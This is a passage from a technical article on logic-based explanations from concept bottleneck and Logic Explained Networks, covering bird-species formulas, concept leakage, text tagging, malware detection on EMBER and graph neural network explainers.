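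One species can have several such keys. For the black-footed albatross, the entropy-based network's formula has six literals and a ReLU network's has four. The two formulas share only one literal, that the bill is not black. A ψ network's formula includes the hooked seabird bill, which a birdwatcher might expect in a description, but the other two formulas omit it.

An identification key is valid only for the species it was made for. A bird with grey legs and a brown crown would satisfy the cuckoo's formula even if its species were not in the collection.

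A reader may also misread the concept names, because in the cleaned labels "grey legs" means that the species usually has grey legs, even if the photograph doesn't show them. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* reports that these species labels agree with the original annotations of each photograph on only about 82% of photograph–attribute pairs. Keeping only the annotations with the highest certainty raises agreement to just 84%. The two disagree because some parts are hidden, some species vary by sex or plumage, and some annotators made mistakes.

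Cleaning the labels matters for short formulas. Suppose annotators recorded grey legs in 80% of a species' photographs and a brown crown in 75%, independently of each other. Both would be recorded in only 60%, so a formula that requires both and is perfect on the cleaned labels would miss 40% of the photographs on the original ones. The best classifier in the audit identified the species from the original annotations only 37.5% of the time. Much of the formulas' success on the birds therefore depends on an encoder that predicts what is typical of a species instead of what a photograph shows.

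### When "grey legs" does not come from the legs

A formula takes its concept scores from the encoder, so it inherits the encoder's mistakes. If the encoder misses the brown crown in a photograph of a cuckoo, the cuckoo formula is false for that photograph. A user can catch such errors by comparing the scores with the photograph.

A correct score that comes from the wrong part of the picture is harder to notice. Every photograph of a black-billed cuckoo has the label "grey legs", even when leaves hide the legs. The encoder can't learn the label from legs that are hidden, but it can recognise the species from its head and return the attributes that go with that species. An encoder that did this flawlessly would have a concept accuracy of 100%.

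The audit used an encoder built to examine patches of 33 × 33 pixels, so that each concept score could be traced to the patch that produced it. The table shows how often that patch was close to the right body part, for photographs in which the part was visible and the encoder had correctly reported the concept.

| Training labels | Head | Body | Wing | Tail | Leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set per species | 80% | 18% | 21% | 1% | 3% |
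| One set per photograph | 59% | 46% | 39% | 8% | 4% |

With species labels, the encoder often used the head to classify the body, wings and tail. Labels for each photograph reduced this. Results for legs and tails were poor with both kinds of label, partly because these parts are small and the grid of patches is coarse.

Concept leakage is information in a concept score beyond the concept itself. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures it in two ways: how much more a predicted concept reveals about the class than its true value does, and how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead defines leakage as the accuracy a model achieves beyond what the best possible predictor could get from the true concepts.

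The second definition cannot detect leakage on the cleaned bird labels. Each species has its own pattern of labels, so the true concepts already allow 100% accuracy, which no model can exceed. With separate labels for each photograph, a standard concept bottleneck model in the audit reached 58.2%, about 21 points above the 37.5% that the annotations supported. Some of that difference may be legitimate, because a photograph can show shades of colour that a noisy yes/no label leaves out.

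Fidelity does not reveal leakage either. The formula and the network receive the same concept scores, so they can agree on every photograph even if the score for "grey legs" is computed from the bird's head. The audit did not include an entropy-based network, but Barbiero and colleagues also trained their encoder on species labels and gave it whole images, so it had at least as much opportunity to use the rest of the bird.

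### Does rounding remove the leakage?

Some researchers give the label head only yes/no concepts, to keep out the extra information in graded scores. This design is called a hard concept bottleneck model. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this an "ad-hoc" limit on the information that reaches the head. An extracted formula has the same limit.

The audit tested how much information rounding removes by training a linear classifier to identify the species from a model's concept scores, first using the graded scores and then the rounded ones. One of the two models was a concept embedding model, which also represents each concept by a list of numbers that its own label head can use.

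| Training labels | Model | Accuracy from graded scores | Accuracy from rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set per species | Concept bottleneck | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| One set per species | Concept embedding | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| One set per photograph | Concept bottleneck | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| One set per photograph | Concept embedding | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With species labels, rounding made almost no difference, because the pattern of 112 yes/no answers already identifies the species, whatever part of the picture they came from. Rounding made more difference when the labels described each photograph, but the concept bottleneck model stayed well above 37.5%.

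Restricting the encoder to smaller image patches had a much larger effect. With species labels, accuracy from the graded scores fell from 72% for an encoder with a wide view to 43% with patches of 33 pixels and 16% with patches of 9 pixels. Concept accuracy, which measures how well the scores match the attributes they are named after, fell from 96% to 90% and then 76%. Training the 33-pixel encoder together with the label head raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

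Another approach penalises the information that concept scores carry about the image while preserving what they carry about the class. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that this reduced leakage and raised class accuracy in six kinds of model on three datasets. It also finds that leakage harms how a model uses concepts far more than how well it detects them, so high concept accuracy does not guarantee that the label head uses the concepts as their names suggest.

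A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters*, an energy-based model scores 0.0017 on leakage about the class, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck, but only because it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful when the list of concepts is incomplete. With 22 bird concepts, a model designed to prevent leakage reached 47.6% accuracy. A model with 500 unnamed values added to the concepts reached 73.3%. Its training penalized wrong predictions made after the true concepts had replaced the predicted ones, so it still responded well when users corrected a concept. Its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were nearly the same as those of the model without leakage.

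That is a good argument for models whose users mainly want accurate predictions and the ability to correct them. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that a partial explanation is still useful. But a class formula with ↔ is meant to be complete, and a formula over 22 concepts has no terms for the other 500 values. If the prediction depends on those values, the formula is at best a partial explanation and ↔ is the wrong symbol.

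### What a formula can reveal about the data

A formula can still expose a bad dataset. An example is the rule "snow and tree if and only if wolf", which Ciravegna and colleagues give as an illustration, not an experimental result. A ranking that placed "snow" first would also raise suspicion, but the formula shows that no feature of the animal is needed to predict "wolf".

This works only if snow and trees are on the list of concepts. If the list covers only the animal's body, the encoder could learn to score "grey fur" highly whenever it detects snow, and the formula might be "grey fur and pointed ears if and only if wolf". The bias would remain, hidden in a concept that looks reasonable. Someone who suspects a shortcut should therefore include it as a concept. They should also train more than once, because one run may select "snow" and another may select a concept that usually accompanies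 it.

Some of the published intensive-care formulas need this kind of scrutiny. For example, the μ network that imitated a black-box classifier produced a formula that predicts death only when the patient's first severity score is *not* high. A doctor would expect the opposite, and could check whether the records, the black box or the extraction caused the discrepancy.

### Using the rules to reject altered images

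Ciravegna and colleagues also used the bird rules to defend against adversarial images, rather than as explanations. An adversarial image is a photograph with small changes, which a person may not notice, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The researchers trained an image network to predict both the 200 species and the attributes, then attacked its species predictions. They added the formulas extracted by LENs to an existing method that rejects an image when the network's predictions for it violate known rules.

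An attack might change the predicted species from a black-billed cuckoo to a yellow-headed blackbird but leave the attribute predictions mostly unchanged. The blackbird's formula requires a yellow forehead and a black primary colour. If the network predicts neither, the species prediction contradicts the formula and the system can reject the image.

The rules significantly increased accuracy under attack, on a measure suited to classifiers that can reject images. The more detailed rules from ReLU networks protected the classifier better than those from μ networks, but took more computation to check. The experiment did not include the entropy-based network, whose shorter formulas would give an attacker fewer conditions to satisfy. The attack targeted only the species predictions. An attacker who knew the rules could also try to change the attribute predictions to match.

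## How was the method adapted to text, malware and graphs?

In the original experiments, each network selected from a prepared list of 10 to 108 concepts. A text classifier selects from a whole vocabulary, and a malware detector can have thousands of file properties as inputs. A network that classifies molecules often has no list of named concepts. To apply LENs to these problems, researchers had to change how the method explains single examples, how it merges minterms, or where the concepts come from.

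### Text: dropping words that did not help

In *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* (2022), Jain, Ciravegna and colleagues used the entropy-based network to predict the tags on questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. The concepts are words, and anyone can check whether a question contains a word, so the doubts about what "grey legs" means in a bird classifier don't arise.

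The difficulty lies in the minterm that explains a single prediction. Relevance measures how much a word matters, but not whether it raised or lowered the score. In one example, a user asks which .NET collection to use for adding several objects at once, and the network predicts the tag C#. Both "C#" and ".NET" have high relevance for that tag, and the question contains only the second, so the standard extraction returns

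¬C# ∧ .NET.

The network chose the tag C# even though the word "C#" was missing, but a reader would conclude that it chose the tag partly because the word was missing.

The revised method, LENp, tests each literal in the minterm:

1. Copy the question and flip one literal, by adding the word if it was absent or removing it if it was present.
2. Run the model on the copy.
3. Keep the literal if the predicted probability of the tag falls, and drop it if the probability rises or stays the same.
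4. Repeat for the other literals, always starting from the original question, and join the remaining ones with AND.

Adding "C#" makes the tag more likely, so LENp drops ¬C# and returns ".NET".

Testing one word at a time can fail when two words are interchangeable. Suppose a model is certain of a tag whenever a question contains at least one of two words, and a question contains both. Removing either word alone leaves the model just as certain, so LENp would drop both and leave no explanation. Graded outputs make exact ties less likely, but a tiny difference can decide whether a word stays.

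LENp also changes how it combines minterms into a class formula. It tests every combination of the k most frequent minterms and keeps the most accurate, instead of adding them one at a time. Full minterms over the same concepts never overlap, so each changes the accuracy by the same amount whatever else is in the formula, and adding every minterm that helps gives the best combination. Once LENp drops literals, however, the explanations can overlap, so adding them one at a time may miss the best combination.

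Suppose 14 validation questions contain ".NET", and ten of them are about C#. Six of those ten also contain "LINQ", the other four contain "WPF", and no other question contains either word. The one-at-a-time method starts with ".NET", the most frequent word, and accepts four questions that are not about C#. Neither of the other words then adds a correct answer, so the formula stays at ".NET". A search through all combinations also tries "LINQ or WPF", which finds the same ten C# questions with no mistakes.

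### Faithfulness, sensitivity and planted words

Jain and colleagues compared LENp with LIME, a popular tool that explains one prediction by fitting a small linear model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, giving each word a score. They tested two versions of LIME, one of which first sorts input values into ranges. For the tags C#, Java and Python, all the methods explained the same random forest, with a LEN trained as its surrogate.

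To measure faithfulness, the researchers flipped the features in an explanation one after another, starting with the most important, and averaged the forest's predicted probability after each flip. A low score means the prediction depended on the features in the explanation. If flipping two words lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0.1, the score is 0.2. An explanation that starts with ¬C# scores badly because flipping that feature adds the word "C#" and raises the probability.

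Sensitivity is the largest change in an explanation when each input value moves by at most 0.02. The last two columns of the table come from a separate test, in which the researchers planted two meaningless features in the training data and checked whether the class-level explanation revealed them.

| Method | Faithfulness score (lower is better) | Sensitivity (lower is better) | Planted features found, weaker bias | Planted features found, stronger bias |
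|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENp | 0.05 | 0 | 80% | 95% |
| Original LEN | 0.50 | 0 | 10% | 55% |
| LIME, values in ranges | 0.44 | 1.40 | 5% | 25% |
| LIME, original values | 0.39 | 1.40 | 0% | 0% |

The original LEN explanations were less faithful than LIME's, so the correction was necessary. The size of LENp's lead is less informative, because LENp selects literals by flipping them and the test also flips them, so LENp should do well on it.

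The sensitivity is zero mostly because of rounding. A change of 0.02 can alter a literal only if the word's score was within 0.02 of the threshold, while LIME fits a new model for every explanation. Stability is useful to readers, but an explanation that was the same for every input would also score zero.

The planted features are a more practical test. In the weaker setting, each feature appeared in 30% of the training questions tagged C#, 5% of the other training questions and 5% of all test questions. In the stronger setting, the 30% rose to 35%, and the researchers required a larger gap between validation and test scores. Out of 20 runs per setting, LENp revealed the features in 16 runs in the weaker setting and 19 in the stronger one, compared with 2 and 11 for the original LEN.

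### A survey of 26 readers

Jain and colleagues also surveyed students and researchers at several universities, asking them to use the explanations. Of the 26 who responded, 13 had experience in machine learning, 10 in computer science and 3 in neither.

Respondents first rated explanations of a single prediction. They found LIME and LENp about equally easy to understand, though LIME's average was slightly higher. LENp did better on the other two tasks, which used class-level explanations.

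| Task | Correct with LIME | Correct with LENp |
|---|---|---|
| Find the word a classifier should ignore | 61.5% (16 people) | 84.6% (22 people) |
| Choose the classifier that generalises better | 50.0% (13 people) | 73.1% (19 people) |

For the first task, the researchers inserted the word "add" into about half of the training questions tagged C#, so the classifier wrongly learned to associate the word with the tag. For the second, they trained two classifiers and added noise to the data of one. Random guessing would give 13 correct answers on average, so LIME's explanations did no better than chance. Guessing would give 19 or more correct answers only about 1.4% of the time.

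This is the most direct evidence that people can use formulas from a LEN to find a fault. But the sample is small, and a gap of six people could shrink in a larger survey. Each respondent also saw both kinds of explanation, so someone who spotted "add" in one could look for it in the other. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of logic either, because the two tools may have selected different words as well as presenting them differently.

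The entropy-based network scored slightly lower as a classifier than a nearly identical ordinary network. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored higher than both. The entropy-based network treats a question as a collection of words, so its formulas can't refer to word order.

### Malware: 800,000 files and thousands of features

*Logically Explainable Malware Detection* (Anthony, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) applied LENs to EMBER, a public dataset of Windows program files. It has 800,000 labelled files, half malicious and half benign. Each yes/no feature records something an analyst can read from the file without running it. One, for example, records whether the file has a digital signature, and another records whether a section of the file has high entropy, meaning that its bytes look random, which often indicates hidden or encrypted code.

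The researchers trained on 600,000 files, tested on 200,000, and varied the number of features. The false alarm rate in the table is the share of benign files that the model classified as malware.

| Model | Accuracy | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| LEN, 10 features | 80.1% | 24.5% |
| LEN, 100 features | 92.1% | 9.0% |
| LEN, 1,000 features | 92.3% | 6.5% |
| LEN, 2,000 features | 92.3% | 7.4% |
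| LEN, all features | 87.0% | 11.8% |
| Deep network from another study | 95% | 4.8% |

The gap between 92.3% and 95% is probably not all due to the LEN. *A Note on Methods for Explainable Malware Analysis*, by Homola, Anthony and colleagues, reviews five kinds of method that the same research group and its partners tried on EMBER. It attributes part of the accuracy of black-box models on this dataset to features that are hard to interpret, such as counts of each byte value, which the researchers left out of their own data. Their ordinary neural network on yes/no features reached 91.3%, slightly less than the LEN. The two networks were trained on different data, so the LEN's lead means little, but there is no sign that the LEN lost accuracy. A decision tree with 200 features reached 91.6%, so the LEN's advantage over a readable model was also small.

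The drop to 87% with all features is more troubling. Anthony and colleagues suggest that converting the data to yes/no features adds many columns and possibly noise, but a LEN is supposed to find the few useful concepts by itself. Here, a separate method based on decision trees chose the 1,000 features, and the network did worse when it had to choose from the full set.

### Why ranking by accuracy favours false alarms

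Anthony and colleagues criticized the standard way of joining minterms, which ranks them by their individual classification accuracy. Suppose a validation set has 500 malicious and 500 benign files.

| Minterm | Malware caught | False alarms | Accuracy alone | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 300 | 100 | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Narrow | 120 | 2 | 61.8% | 98.4% |

The broad minterm ranks first because it catches more malware, although its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is only 75%. Joining minterms with OR can add alarms but can't remove any, so its 100 false alarms remain whatever is added later. If the number of minterms is limited, broad ones are also chosen first. Four narrow minterms that each caught different malware would together catch 480 files with eight false alarms, an accuracy of 97.2%.

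Tailored-LEN, their revised extraction method, selects minterms by precision instead. It starts with a threshold equal to the network's precision and joins all the minterms that reach it. It then lowers the threshold in small steps as long as the formula becomes more accurate on validation data. It returns to the starting threshold, raises it in the same way, and keeps the best formula from either direction.

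If a step is too small to admit a new minterm, the accuracy stays the same and the search in that direction ends, even if the next step would have improved it.

The schemes for merging minterms differ greatly in cost:

| Scheme | Minterms in the formula | Formulas to test on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | The k most frequent | None |
| Standard | The k most accurate, each kept only if it helps | k |
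| LENp | The best combination of k | 2ᵏ − 1 |
| Tailored | All those above a precision threshold | One per threshold |

With ten minterms, the standard scheme tests ten formulas and LENp tests 1,023. Tailored-LEN has to measure the precision of each minterm once, but with steps of 0.01 it then tests at most about a hundred formulas, however many minterms there are. The standard scheme also requires the user to find a good value of k, which can mean repeating the whole process.

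### More faithful formulas, but longer ones

Anthony and colleagues compared three of these schemes on 25,000 files with 5 to 25 features. Fidelity is again the agreement between the formula and the network, and length is the number of terms. The values below follow the order of the legend in the published charts.

| Features | Fidelity: raw | Fidelity: tailored | Fidelity: standard | Length: raw | Length: tailored | Length: standard |
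|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 86% | 81% | 65 | 4 | 13 |
| 10 | 100% | 87% | 82% | 1,860 | 25 | 20 |
| 15 | 98% | 85% | 78% | 10,110 | 49 | 10 |
| 20 | 96% | 85% | 75% | 23,100 | 108 | 21 |
| 25 | 93% | 84% | 73% | 42,175 | 225 | 20 |

The tailored formulas agree with the network on more files than the standard ones do, by 5 to 11 percentage points. Anthony and colleagues also describe them as less complex, but judging by the charts, that is true only with five features. With 25 features, the tailored formula is about eleven times as long as the standard one and too long to take in at a glance.

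Every raw length is an exact multiple of the number of features. For example, 42,175 is 25 × 1,687. This would happen if each minterm contained every feature, so the network's relevance scores apparently removed none of them. Only the separate feature selection kept the list of features short.

The falling fidelity of the raw formulas fits this explanation. Five features allow only 32 patterns, so 18,750 training files can easily cover the common ones. Twenty-five features allow more than 33 million, so new files can easily have patterns that match no minterm in the formula.

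The comparison stops at 25 features, but the network with 92.3% accuracy used 1,000. Users therefore can't assume that the most accurate detector's formula would have a fidelity of 84% or be short enough to read.

Explanations of single files are much shorter. One example is that the file has a high-entropy section, is not a shared library and has no debugging information. A cybersecurity expert recognised this combination as typical of malware that is packed to hide its code. The expert found all the sample explanations meaningful, but more general than those from concept learning, a slower method that searches for logical descriptions directly.

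Homola and colleagues are more reserved in their later review, calling the class-level rules from LENs "often too complex" and acknowledging that simplifying them can reduce fidelity. Malware experts told them that many explanations from the various methods were simpler and less insightful than hoped. Homola and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to the data, because properties read from a file without running it show little of what the program does.

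Their review also leaves out a negation. Anthony and colleagues give a rule that combines a high-entropy section with *no* digital signature. The review's version has a high-entropy section and a signature, yet the review describes it as a sign of packed or unsigned malware.

Some of the same researchers have since extracted malware rules without a LEN. In *Rule Extraction and Interaction-Aware Explainability for AI-Driven Malware Detection*, Anthony, Galadima and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary network on EMBER and built general rules from the output of Anchor, a tool that finds conditions sufficient for a single prediction. The rules had an F1 score of 83% and showed that the network relied largely on structural oddities in files rather than behaviour typical of known attacks.

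### Graphs: learning the concepts as well

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network classifies graphs by repeatedly updating each node with information from its neighbours. Graphs usually come without a list of labelled concepts for a LEN to use, and the network to be explained may already be trained.

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* introduces GLGExplainer, which learns the concepts from pieces of the graphs:

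1. An existing tool, PGExplainer, marks the edges that mattered most for each prediction. Deleting the other edges leaves one or more small pieces.
2. A second graph network converts each piece into a list of ten numbers, so that similar pieces get similar lists.
3. The system learns a few prototypes, which are reference points among these lists, and assigns each piece to the nearest one.
4. A prototype counts as present in a graph if at least one of the graph's pieces belongs to it. These yes/no values are the concepts.
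5. An entropy-based network learns to predict the original network's answers from the concepts, and the usual extraction gives a formula for each class.

People name the concepts afterwards by looking at pieces assigned to each prototype. In molecules, for example, nitro groups (a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms) were assigned to one prototype.

Step 3 rounds values, which normally blocks training because a tiny change in a weight leaves a rounded value unchanged. GLGExplainer therefore uses the rounded values to make predictions and the unrounded ones to compute gradients. In a test without rounding, the entropy-based network still imitated the graph network well but its formulas did not, and adding rounding more than doubled the formulas' score.

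### Why GLGExplainer needs no entropy penalty

The researchers turned off the entropy penalty partly because rounding already assigns each piece to a single concept. They also argue that training all the parts together produces useful concepts without the penalty.

The short list of concepts probably matters at least as much. GLGExplainer used two, four or six prototypes, so its tables have at most 4, 16 or 64 rows even if a class depends on every concept. The researchers tried several numbers of prototypes and chose the smallest that gave good results on validation data. This choice limits the size of the tables, as λ does in the original method.

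Formulas can still become long. The formula for one class in the synthetic dataset has nine conjunctions of six concepts each, or 54 literals. The researchers print only the 17 positive literals and ask the reader to treat any concept missing from a conjunction as negated.

### What the graph formulas revealed

The researchers tested GLGExplainer on three datasets. BAMultiShapes consists of 1,000 artificial graphs that may contain a house, a grid or a wheel, and graphs with exactly two of these shapes form the positive class. Mutagenicity has 4,337 molecules, some of which cause genetic mutations. The hospital data come from sensors that recorded face-to-face contacts on a ward in Lyon, and the task is to tell whether the person at the centre of a contact network is a doctor or a nurse.

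| Task | Entropy-based network agrees with graph network | Formulas match true labels | Graph network matches true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 96% | 96% | 99% |
| Mutagenicity | 81% | 79% | 86% |
| Hospital contacts | 85% | 85% | 86% |

The researchers call the first of these measures fidelity, but it compares two networks, and none of the columns compares the formulas with the graph network they are meant to explain. For the molecules, the last two columns show only that the formulas and the graph network agree on at least 65% of cases, although the true figure is probably higher.

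The formula for mutagenic molecules is "nitro group, or nitro group and something else", which simplifies to "nitro group". Chemists do associate nitro groups with mutations, but they also associate mutations with three or more fused carbon rings. There are only two prototypes, so the rings fall under "other", along with everything else that isn't a nitro group.

The artificial graphs gave the most convincing result. Graphs with all three shapes belong to the negative class, but GLGExplainer's formulas put them in the positive one. The formulas matched the network's behavior, because it had misclassified every such graph in the training data. A formula fitted to the true labels would have missed this error. The network's 99% test accuracy did not reveal it either, because these graphs were rare and did not occur in the test set.

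However, one of the concepts in that formula contains part of the logic. Its prototype came to represent pieces with two or more shapes, because such pieces appeared only in the positive class. The presence of this concept alone is enough for a positive answer, and a reader has to inspect the pieces to see that it means "house and grid" in some graphs and another pair in others.

### When the concepts are hard to recognise

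In *LogicXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) object that explainers of this type measure fidelity with abstract concepts, while users see pictures of graph fragments. Their main example is another system, GraphTrail. Its reported fidelity on the mutagenicity data was 66%, but none of the fragments in its final explanation was chemically valid or matched a molecule in the dataset.

GLGExplainer takes its fragments from real graphs, so they are valid, but a fragment can still be a poor example of its group. In the hospital data, on average only 78% of the fragments assigned to a prototype had its most common label, so a name based on one typical fragment would not fit many of the others. Geng and colleagues instead define each concept by an exact pattern of connections and the network's response to it, and test the final rules directly on graphs.

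GLGExplainer also performs poorly when the goal is to classify individual nodes instead of whole graphs, the task it was designed for. *GnnXemplar* (2025) tested it on eight node-classification datasets. GLGExplainer returned no formula on three, ran out of memory on three more, and had fidelities of 0.22 and 0.30 on the other two. *GnnXemplar* points out that fragments rarely repeat exactly in large real-world graphs, which leaves little for prototypes to summarise.

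*Logic Explanation of AI Classifiers by Categorical Explaining Functors* (2025) takes a more theoretical approach to the fidelity problem. It attributes the limited fidelity of LENs to explanations that are not fully coherent with one another, and proposes a mapping from classifiers to explanations that preserves logical consistency.

### Breast tissue as a graph of cells

*Digital Histopathology with Graph Neural Networks* applies similar ideas to microscope images of breast tissue. The researchers converted each image into a graph with cells as nodes and edges between neighbouring cells. A graph network distinguished cancer from non-cancer with 89.7% accuracy on 78 test images, and classified four types of tissue with 80.7% accuracy.

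To find concepts, the researchers grouped the network's internal responses to cells into clusters, then trained a μ network on the clusters present in each image. For one image of invasive cancer, the explanation used two of 128 concepts and left out 17 others that were present. The researchers interpreted one as dividing cells and the other as nuclei with a complex, uneven structure. Both interpretations sound medically plausible, but they are the researchers' own. As a next step, the researchers propose asking clinicians to name and check the concepts.

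With a moderate L1 penalty, accuracy from the concepts alone rose from 71% with four clusters to 82% with 256, then fell to 73% with 512. More clusters also made the explanations longer and the groups less distinct. The study suggests the Concept Encoder Module as a possible remedy. This component builds concepts and a LEN into the graph network, so the network learns its concepts during training and needs no separate clustering.
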